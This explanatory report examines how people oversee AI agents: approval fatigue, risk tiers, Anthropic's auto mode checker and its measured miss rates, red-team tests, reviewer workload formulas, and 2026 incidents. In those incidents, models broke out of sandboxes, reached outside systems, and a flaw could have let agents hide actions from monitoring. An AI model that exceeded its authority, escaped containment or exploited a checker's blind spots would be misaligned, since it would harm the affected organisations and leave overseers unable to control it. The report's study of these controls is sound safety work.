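In every simulated case, asking reviewers about every action was less safe than asking about a selection. No real reviewers took part, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire. The simulation makes the argument precise, but only a study of people could show whether there is a point beyond which more requests reduce safety, and where it lies.

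The best shares are also surprisingly high for an argument in favour of asking less, probably because 83 of the 125 actions (66%) counted as dangerous. An agent doing ordinary office work would propose far fewer dangerous actions, so the best share would presumably be lower.

Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones, with a reviewer who had a capacity of 25. When the system sent the reviewer 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When it sent 26%, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100 harmless actions. A company that asks reviewers to approve every action may therefore make it easy for an attacker to wear them down.

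### OpenAI's tiers for Operator

Operator was an OpenAI agent that used a web browser as a person would. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) sorted tasks and actions by how severe the possible harm was and how easily it could be reversed. Operator could search for shoes freely, but it had to ask before it completed a purchase, sent an email or deleted a calendar event. On sensitive sites such as email, a "watch mode" paused it whenever the user became inactive or left the page. It was supposed to refuse some tasks, including bank transactions and share trading. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, users also had to enter passwords and payment details themselves.

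OpenAI first ran the model without these safeguards on 100 typical tasks and found 13 errors. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, and included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI reports that confirmations cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. On a separate set of 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. That percentage measures only how often the agent asked, and a user who confirmed without reading would still have missed the wrong date on the reminder.

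OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent's confirmation rate was 91% overall, but 99.9% to 100% for the most serious actions it could take with approval, which were completing financial transactions, changing permissions and sending high-stakes messages. The agent was supposed to refuse high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, and it refused 89% of them.

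OpenAI had trained these models to ask for confirmation, so whether they asked depended on their own judgement. AWS warns against relying on a language model to classify risk if it reads the same untrusted material as the request, because an attacker's text could cause it to classify a dangerous action as harmless. It recommends using fixed rules for the final decision, with a model's assessment as an optional input. AWS's tiers also require approval for more than high-risk actions. Agents may read without asking, but even a low-risk change needs one reviewer, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, which can mean several reviewers.

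### The Singapore Consensus

The 2026 Singapore Consensus came out of a scientific meeting in Singapore in May 2026 and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents concludes that people cannot approve each action as agents take on longer and more complex tasks. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, along with monitoring, batch review and help from other AI systems. Developers can relax the approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

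The contributors included people from universities, governments, civil society, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Their agreement shows that selective approval has become the mainstream position. It is weaker evidence that the method works, because the report mostly compares existing practices and describes the field as being at an early stage. Companies that sell agents also have a commercial interest in having them interrupt users less often.

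### Where the sorting can fail

A tiered rule depends on rating an action's risk before anyone has looked at it, and even attentive reviewers may disagree about the rating. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic one called 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. The three reviewers' agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these did.

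The usual remedy is to send anything unfamiliar to a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a design in which software first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows those on a safe list, and sends the rest to a human. An unforeseen action therefore reaches a reviewer unless it resembles something on the safe list. That exception is serious, as the report.csv leak in the invoice example shows.

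Experience can improve the lists. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes agents that help scientists run computing jobs. By default, an agent may edit files in the user's project directories without asking, but it must ask before writing anywhere else in her home directory, because a change there could alter the agent's own permissions. It must also ask before submitting a job, even if she has turned off confirmation for routine commands. The developers made these refinements after using the system, which suggests that an organisation's first set of tiers is likely to be incomplete.

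Harm can also build up from steps that are each too small to trigger a request for approval. An agent that pays a wrong $40 bill 300 times has spent $12,000 without asking anyone. Software can keep a running total, and *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) suggests that the program coordinating the agents should call for a review when it detects unusual behaviour or accumulating cost. If every payment repeats the same mistake, the earlier numbers would justify a review after about 92 payments, when the total passes $3,676. Totals help less when the danger comes from the combination of steps, as in Turan's example of an agent that reads a secret, writes it to a public file and then publishes the file.

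Plan approval would catch such a combination if the agent disclosed it and then kept to the plan, but agents do not always do so. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of a programming agent with four language models and eight variations of a plan. A standard plan helped the agent solve more problems, and periodic reminders reduced violations of the plan. The agent did worse with a poor plan than with none, so approving a poor plan may be worse than letting the agent work alone. The study measured success at programming, not how often departures from a plan cause harm.

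The workflow in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* has the agent review tool failures and material changes to the plan before it reports back. That review is soon enough for a document the user can still correct, but too late for a payment. Even with an approved plan, the agent should therefore ask again before an irreversible step.

Tiers also go out of date as models, attacks and businesses change. OpenAI originally trained a single confirmation policy into the model. With a later model, it moved the policy into written instructions that accompany each task, partly so it could correct problems quickly, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). Developers can adjust the rules for their own products, while OpenAI keeps a separate policy for high-risk actions.

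Standing permissions also need maintenance, because a reviewer who approves a type of action for all future cases is relying on circumstances that may change. AWS would limit each permission to a specific command or resource, make it revocable, and either exclude riskier actions or have someone reconfirm permission for them at intervals.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that software could learn approval thresholds from the user's behaviour, so that someone who always approves web searches no longer has to. This is sensible for web searches, but a tired reviewer also approves nearly everything, and software that learned from her approvals would stop requesting approval for the actions she had stopped reading. It is safer to relax a tier based on what happened after approval, such as how many of those actions someone later had to reverse.

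## The case for automated checks with people monitoring

Under a tiered rule, most actions go ahead without anyone examining them first. Supporters of automated checks want software to examine every action and block the harmful ones, while people set the rules, watch the agent, interrupt it when necessary and audit its work afterwards. Software doesn't tire after many requests as people do. It also lowers *k*, the cost of one review in the earlier formula, to almost nothing, so even actions that are rarely harmful are worth checking.

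### How auto mode works

Anthropic offers such a check, called auto mode, in its programming agent Claude Code. It began as a research preview on the company's Team plan, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

Some actions skip the check, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The agent may read and search files freely, because that changes nothing. It may also edit files inside the project folder, on the assumption that developers keep a history of those files and can review the changes. Everything else goes to the check, including most commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, users can add rules that always block an action or always require their approval, and these rules apply before the check.

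The checker is a second language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, such as the text of a command. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because they might persuade it to make a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the results of earlier actions, such as the text of a web page, because an attacker may have planted instructions there. A separate program scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attack.

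Without the results, the checker can't tell whether the agent looked up or invented a detail that the user never mentioned, such as the job number when the agent proposes to cancel job abc123. Anthropic accepted this limitation partly because the checker did worse on its test cases when it received the explanations and results too. The company has since given the checker some facts about its surroundings, such as whether the destination of an upload is public or private.

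The checker compares each action with more than twenty rules, which cover actions such as permanently destroying data, sending it to outsiders and switching off logs. It also decides whether the user authorised the action, and it is instructed to interpret permission narrowly. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode is designed to block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine.

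Each check has up to two stages. A fast first pass gives a yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags the action, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the first pass flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full check blocked 0.4%.

### What happens after a block

The agent can continue the task after a block. It receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer method, not a workaround. It can also ask the user. In one case Anthropic describes, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt, and the user was asked what to do next.

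After the checker blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. Repeated blocks may mean that the agent is pursuing something the user doesn't want, or that the checker has misunderstood the task, and a person can better judge which. If the agent is running in the background with nobody to ask, the program stops. If the checker fails to return a verdict on an action, Claude Code denies the action, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*.

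### From option to default

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, according to Hall (2026) in *PSA*. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week, extending it beyond programming. Anthropic's documentation now lists it as the starting mode for Claude Code in the terminal and VS Code on every plan. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start with manual approval, and other users can switch back to it. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, wrote that he "couldn't imagine going back to permission prompts", according to Mint's *Anthropic turns Claude Code's auto mode on by default*.

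One argument for the change was that many users had already stopped approving actions one by one. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

For those users, auto mode adds a check where there was little or none. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

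### Watching and interrupting

The best evidence on how people supervise an agent without approving each step comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, before auto mode. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

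Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving actions to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. It therefore argues against rules requiring a person to approve every action, which it expects to create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

The figures fit that explanation, but they are weak evidence that monitoring prevents harm. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the common reasons listed. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more guidance. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same data as showing that agents get more freedom without much more intervention. Even the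 experienced users did not interrupt about 91% of turns.

The users with 750 sessions may also be unusual. The data covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so users with that many sessions must have started several a day. Programmers can also test an agent's work before releasing it, which lawyers and doctors often can't do.

Monitoring gets harder as tasks become longer and more complex. Half of all turns lasted about 45 seconds or less, but by early January one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long. When customers built their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none.

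An agent can make monitoring easier by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it asked more often than users interrupted. Auto mode partly counteracts this by encouraging Claude to continue without asking, which saves the user time but removes some chances to notice a misunderstanding.

### Auditing a sample

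People can also review a sample of actions after they have taken effect. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a month and an auditor examines 300 at random. If one action in 100 is wrong, she has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If a single action that month was disastrous, she has a 3% chance of finding it, and she would find it only after it had done harm.

Finding no errors in a sample of 300 actions also gives limited reassurance, because the error rate could still be almost 1%, or nearly 100 wrong actions a month. Random audits are good at revealing repeated mistakes, which the organisation can then prevent by changing a rule. But they can't stop the first wrongful disclosure or payment, and they are unlikely to find rare mistakes.

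An auditor can do better by choosing which actions to review. On 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded its authority, the first stage of auto mode missed 6.6%, and the two stages together missed 17%. The second stage must therefore have released about 10% of the harmful actions after the first had flagged them. It also released about 8% of harmless actions this way. An auditor who read only the actions that were flagged and then released would review a small share of the traffic but see about 60% of the misses. That estimate rests on few cases, but it suggests that reviewing these actions would find more misses than reviewing the same number at random.

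Anthropic reviewed sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The lower rate in auto mode is encouraging, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their work or habits. The percentages also don't show how common such harm is overall, because the sample contained only flagged sessions.

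Audits depend on complete records. In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, an executive at Extreme Networks, which sells network equipment, imagines an agent that repairs a fault at four in the morning. A person reads the log a few hours later, sees that the network is stable and moves on. The log doesn't show that the agent made three other changes, all broader than intended. The warning applies to any audit, because someone who checks only whether the task succeeded will miss harm done along the way.

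### How many harmful actions get through

Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, for two weeks to attack the check. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real programming sessions, Anthropic strengthened the check, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. A more independent test comes from Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, who gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. The results differ widely:

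| Harmful actions tested | Share the check allowed |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's permission (Anthropic) | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data (Anthropic) | 5.7% |
| Synthetic attacks, before changes to the check (Apollo) | 12% |
| Synthetic attacks, after the changes (Apollo) | 7% |
| 142 actions from ambiguous requests (Ji and colleagues) | 81.0% |
| The 91 of those actions that reached the check (Ji and colleagues) | 70.3% |

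Apollo's result suggests that the changes also work on new attacks. Among the attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen, the check now caught about half of those it had previously missed, but it missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The 7% miss rate applies only to attacks designed to defeat the check, and Anthropic warns against assuming the same rate in ordinary use.

The 17% figure is closer to ordinary use but less precise, because it represents about nine misses in 52 actions. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also included only actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so it leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed.

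Ji and colleagues made the task much harder. They asked the agent to delete old branches or stored files, cancel jobs and restart services when the permitted targets closely resembled forbidden ones. For example, the agent might have to cancel one user's stale jobs in a queue that also held other people's. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 were file edits inside the project, which the check was designed to ignore, and 51 of those edits were harmful. The check also blocked 31.9% of the safe actions it received. The share of tasks completed safely rose only from 29.7% without the check to 32.8% with it.

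The test used one model as the agent and artificial tasks, and it covers auto mode as of April 2026. The paper says neither of its miss rates is comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because it deliberately tested the boundary of what the user had authorised. The finding is still important because people often give vague instructions. A check that works well on clear cases may offer little protection when the user hasn't said exactly which files or jobs she means, so the agent has good reason to ask her.

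Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to run a test of planted instructions. None of 720 attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average without auto mode, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance. The test gives clearer evidence for automated checks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with an automatic reviewer.

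### Shared blind spots

If the agent and its checker are similar models, they may make the same mistake. Auto mode's checker originally ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also the agent in the test by Ji and colleagues. It now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, but can fall back on the agent's own model if Sonnet 5 is unavailable. Withholding the agent's explanations from the checker prevents the agent from using them to persuade it, but both can still misread the user's request in the same way.

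Anthropic's description of the misses makes this worry more plausible. In most of the misses it examined, the checker identified the action as dangerous but mistook something the user had said for permission. An overeager agent makes much the same error when it proposes the action. The check also missed a larger share of the real overreaches (17%) than of the synthetic leaks (5.7%), although the leaks may have been easier to recognise.

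Using a different model as the checker might help. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests whether guardrail models can distinguish authorised from unauthorised uses of the same operation. One model judged both cases correctly in only four of 24 test pairs, while two others did so in 20 and 23. The choice of checker can matter a great deal, though the test doesn't show whether a checker from another company would catch more of Claude's mistakes.

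### Who checks the checker

Most of the favourable evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells auto mode and benefits when its agents work longer without interruption. That includes the experiment with paid testers, in which the check stopped 89% of dangerous commands. Anthropic paid for outside testing and published its 17% miss rate, which counts in its favour, but it chose which tests to commission and report.

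A second automated checker would itself need checking. People can avoid this regress because they don't have to check the checker in real time. They can test it on thousands of known harmful and harmless actions, examine a sample of its decisions, and repeat the test after each change. This is easier than testing human reviewers, who get tired and may behave differently when they know someone is watching. But a checker that applies a rule wrongly makes the same mistake for every customer, while a human reviewer's misunderstanding affects only the requests she handles.

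Tests also go out of date. Since April, Anthropic has changed the checker's default model and the information it receives, so the result from Ji and colleagues may no longer hold. They published their code, so others could repeat the test. One of the gaps they identified appears to remain. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which tested a later version of Claude Code, notes that file operations inside the working folder still skip the check.

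Simon Willison, a software developer, responded to Anthropic's results on his blog in August 2026. He agreed that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that the check had allowed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. He wanted more independent confirmation, and he doubted that any version could stop some attacks hidden in third-party software. He preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

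## The case for limiting agents to what people can supervise

Willison's preference for agents that cannot reach anything valuable fits a fourth view. Its supporters agree that nobody can review everything an agent does, but they would have the agent do less rather than have software review the rest. If a company's one reviewer can properly check 120 payments a day, the agent may make no more than 120.

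### Green's argument about oversight policies

The fullest argument for this position, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021), predates today's agents. Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies on software that helps officials decide matters such as bail, welfare benefits and child protection. Of these, 20 restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input.

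Green's first premise is that people can't do the job these policies give them. London police supervising live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges did overrule risk scores, but often to detain people the algorithm had recommended for release, and they were often harsher with Black defendants than with white defendants who had the same score. So people tend to reject good suggestions as well as accept bad ones. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it, and explanations can make people trust a bad recommendation more. Green does cite one exception, a child-welfare office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of their tool's errors. The premise therefore describes a strong tendency, and a particular office might do better.

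The second premise is that requiring human oversight makes a flawed system look acceptable. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation rather than the software, although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Wisconsin's highest court let judges consult a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion, and it upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that such a score is useless if it may never change a sentence and needs to be good enough to rely on if it does, and the judge's discretion solves neither problem.

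Elish was concerned with who takes the blame after an accident, while Green's objection applies earlier, when an organisation decides whether to adopt the system.

He concludes that a government agency should have to show that human oversight works before relying on it. The agency would write a report on whether the use is acceptable at all, how much human discretion the decision needs, and whether the algorithm is reliable enough for the stakes. If the plan depends on people overseeing the algorithm, the agency would test their oversight in a laboratory, first with members of the public and then with the officials who would do the job. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan, as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, does for surveillance technology.

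For agents, this would mean testing the reviewers before giving the agent access to the bank account. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. If a company's reviewers did no better than Anthropic's paid testers, who missed most of the dangerous commands, the company could hardly call their approval a safeguard.

But Green's argument doesn't necessarily call for weaker agents. He also rejects a general ban, and would let an algorithm decide mostly alone where the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy. A supporter of automated checks could accept his burden of proof and try to meet it with test results. His argument does exclude giving an agent more authority because a human will be watching, unless there is evidence that the human can do something useful.

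### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, do want to rule out one kind of agent. They sort systems into five levels by how much the model controls:

| What the model does | What people still control |
|---|---|
| Produces output that has no effect on what the program does next | Everything |
| Chooses between paths that developers wrote | How each path works |
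| Chooses a tool and what to put into it | Which functions the program carries out |
| Decides which steps to take and when to stop | Which tools exist |
| Writes new code and runs it | Nothing |

Each added level of autonomy removes a limit that people could have set on the agent. For instance, developers who supply all the code can prevent the agent from contacting outsiders, but an agent that writes its own code may find a way to do so that they did not foresee. The paper draws on descriptions of agents from research, companies and the press to assess how more autonomy would affect each of 14 values, such as privacy, safety and efficiency. It finds many foreseeable harms from full autonomy and "no clear benefit".

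The paper is a reasoned survey and does not measure how often agents cause harm. Its claim about benefits also seems too strong, since by the same analysis agents become more helpful as they gain autonomy. Much also depends on how full autonomy is defined. Programming agents now routinely write and run code, so by the table alone, products in ordinary use are already fully autonomous. Elsewhere the paper defines full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". Under that definition, an agent that runs its scripts in a sealed-off workspace would be acceptable, provided the workspace really is sealed.

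Mitchell and colleagues (2026) put more emphasis on helping people supervise well. But reviewers can lose skill when they stop doing the underlying work, so a limit that suits them this year may have to be lowered later.

### How to restrain an agent

The simplest restraint is to withhold a permission. In the invoice example, the agent could prepare the totals and leave the user to send them to the auditor. The agent could not send files, so nobody would have to recognise report.csv as a leak. An organisation can also allow only reversible actions. An agent would then be unable to delete a database, whereas a tiered rule would let it do so with approval.

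Isolation limits what an agent can reach. After its models broke into outside systems in 2026, Anthropic moved its riskiest internal security tests to stronger sandboxes and began blocking outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. It also reduced the number of accounts, human and automated, that can reach customer data or the files that make up its models.

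Limits on speed, spending and the number of agents cap the damage from a mistake that nobody has noticed yet, which is why trading firms put them on automated orders. Suppose *n* agents each make up to *r* payments an hour, of at most *v* dollars each, and someone notices a fault after *t* hours. The loss cannot exceed

*n* × *r* × *v* × *t*.

Using fewer agents and limiting how often they act reduces how much they could lose overnight, and can make it practical again for people to approve each action. Five agents that each make ten payments an hour of up to $200 could lose $160,000 in the sixteen hours between working days. One agent that makes two such payments an hour could lose $6,400. The five agents would make 1,200 payments a day and need ten reviewers, while the single agent would make 48, few enough for one reviewer to check them all.

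The loss can still be large if *t*, the time before anyone notices, is long. Over ninety days, even the slow agent could lose $864,000. A fixed total is safer, such as an account that never holds more than $5,000 and that only a person can refill. None of these limits helps much with harm that doesn't accumulate the way financial losses do, such as the leak of a medical record, which even a slow agent can cause.

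### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026

OpenAI was one of two leading developers that restricted their own agents in 2026 because they could not contain or monitor them well enough. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped using its most advanced models in its research clusters for work that let them execute code. In August it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it ran smaller tests, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

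A second pause followed in September, after a model in training got online from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access and reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and stopped them from using tools, "defined broadly", according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

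OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its models on 1 October, eleven days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its research environments and repaired the weaknesses they found. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company now trains its most advanced models without internet access and intends to keep doing so until it has adequate safeguards. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had separately found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier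 AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems (Diario TI, *Anthropic frena las evaluaciones externas de IA tras incidentes de ciberseguridad*). The company then paused outside security testing of unreleased models for several weeks, and its own testing briefly. According to Mills and Sabin's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it also halted some reinforcement learning, although it had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its safety rules.

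By 31 August both kinds of testing had resumed, but some training environments still needed a manual review or better detection software. Anthropic had added a program that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay its newest model by six weeks and limit employees' use of it until then, because its safeguards were not yet good enough for the model's abilities. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be longer if progress was unsatisfactory by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). This comes closer to the fourth view than the earlier pauses did, because Anthropic held the model back before release rather than after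 an accident.

The pauses show that large companies can stop for a while and survive, but they are weaker evidence that restraint will last. Most ended within weeks. The companies themselves decided when it was safe to continue, and they resumed because they had improved their containment and monitoring. Green would want someone outside the company to approve the decision to resume. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction by giving outside evaluators, including METR, the kind of access to its models that employees have.

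### What restraint costs

Limiting what an agent can do makes it less useful. Mitchell and colleagues (2025) mention agents that could help a blind person on a busy staircase, or defuse bombs. OpenAI writes that its stricter security caused "great cost and delays" to its research. People who do the work instead of an agent also make mistakes, and Green accepts that there is evidence that algorithms predict more accurately and consistently than officials. A fair comparison therefore includes the restrained agent, the unrestrained one and the employee who would otherwise do the job.

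How much usefulness is lost also depends on the restraint. Removing a permission that the agent never uses doesn't make it less useful, but limiting it to two payments an hour may remove the reason for having it.

A harder problem is that competitors may not hold back. Amodei suggested that Anthropic would not stand by while others overtook it, and he hopes its delay will lead them to call for a broader halt. He is open to limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research, but would prefer a law that blocks the training and release of new models until their developers have matching safeguards. The proposal would suit Anthropic because its rivals would face the same restrictions, but it could still be right.

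Competition is a weaker excuse for leaving agents unlimited when a company only uses them. A company that limits its payment agent gives up some speed but avoids losses that its rivals still risk, so it may well come out ahead. But when an agent's mistakes harm customers or strangers, a careless company keeps the savings without bearing the harm, so the case for a rule that binds every company is stronger.

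### When the limit itself fails

The incidents that led to these pauses were failures of limits. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had deliberately run the models without their usual safeguards against hacking, and that a mistake in an outside tester's setup connected them to the internet. OpenAI had also removed the usual safeguards before the Hugging Face incident because it expected the models to stay in their sandbox. Green's point about false security applies here too, because both companies trusted one protection enough to give up another.

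Such a mistake can go unnoticed for a long time. According to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar, the earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened in April, and nobody detected it for about three months. Anthropic started checking its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic acknowledged in a later assessment that its tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

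Anthropic now asks outside testers to check the setup before every run, block the internet by default, define the permitted actions and monitor the model as it works. These precautions would probably have caught the misconfiguration, but they require the monitoring that restraint was supposed to make less necessary. They also help less when an agent needs dangerous access to do its job. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access in its tests and counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs.

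A complete block on internet access is easier to check than a list of exceptions. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI kept a few connections for purposes such as logging and authentication, and its test agents found weaknesses in almost every one of those services. A complete block can work for a model in training, but not for an agent that pays suppliers, because that agent has to reach the bank.

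## Can human reviewers keep up? Time, queues and cost

How many agents people can supervise depends mainly on how often the agents ask and how long each answer takes. Suppose *N* agents each propose *a* actions an hour, a review takes *s* seconds, and reviewers spend a share *u* of their working time reviewing. The number of reviewers on duty must then be at least

*N* × *a* × *s* ÷ (3,600 × *u*),

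where 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Fifty agents that each propose 60 actions an hour make 3,000 requests. At 30 seconds each, that is 25 hours of reviewing every hour, so 25 people would have to review without a pause.

Nobody can do that all day. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Those operators were supervising vehicles, so 70% is only a rough guide for people who approve commands or payments. If reviewers are busy 70% of the time, the 50 agents need 36 of them. If the agents run day and night, covering them takes about 150 people on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and illness.

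Rejections add to the load. If reviewers reject one request in five and the agents keep resubmitting until they get approval, 3,000 completed actions take 3,750 requests and 45 reviewers.

Risk tiers reduce reviewers' workload, but by less than they reduce the number of requests. If the agents ask only about the riskiest 5% of their actions, they make 150 requests an hour, and two reviewers are enough if each request takes 30 seconds. But the riskiest actions most deserve careful review, and four minutes per request would require 15 reviewers. A 95% cut in requests would then save only 58% of the staff. The same formula applies to officers who approve military targets and to staff who help driverless vehicles remotely, with very different values for *s*.

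### Why faster agents gain so little

Suppose an agent takes 60 seconds to prepare an action and a reviewer takes 30 seconds to approve it, for a total of 90 seconds. If a new model cuts preparation to one second, each action takes 31 seconds. The whole process is then only 2.9 times faster, although the agent is 60 times faster. Even an agent that needed no time would only triple the speed, a limit programmers know as Amdahl's law.

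The faster the agent, the more speed a company gives up by keeping the reviewer. Dropping approval would make the old agent 1.5 times as fast and the new one 31 times as fast. Companies therefore become more tempted to drop approval as agents get faster, whether or not the agents also get safer.

A reviewer who takes 30 seconds per request clears at most 120 an hour, however many agents are waiting. If 50 agents share one reviewer, each gets an approval about once every 25 minutes.

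### How many agents one person can serve

Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate at once "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from how long a robot can work effectively without attention and how much effort it takes to put it back on course. For an agent that works for 120 seconds between requests and needs 30 seconds of review,

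fan-out = 120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5.

While one agent works, the reviewer has time to answer four others. If the agent in the earlier example takes one second to prepare instead of 60, fan-out falls from three to about one, so the agent practically needs its own reviewer.

A high fan-out doesn't always mean that more work gets done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down can lengthen the time it may be left alone, although it may then get less done. A claim that one employee can supervise thirty agents is therefore hard to judge without knowing how much the agents do.

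The formula also gives an upper limit, because it assumes that each request arrives just as the reviewer finishes the last one. Olsen and Goodrich expect the effort per robot to rise with the number of robots, since the operator has to remember what each was doing. If recalling an agent's task adds ten seconds to each review, fan-out drops from five to four.

Cummings and Mitchell corrected the formula to account for waiting by adding the average wait to the review time. A 30-second wait would reduce the five agents to three. They tested the correction in a simulation where one operator supervised four drones on a mission against enemy air defences. Including waits reduced the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, and by 36% even in a highly automated system that needed the operator only for exceptions. Most of the delay came from operators losing track of the situation and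 not realising that a drone needed them. This problem should matter less at an approval gate, because the gate sends the reviewer a request, but she can still miss the request while busy with another agent.

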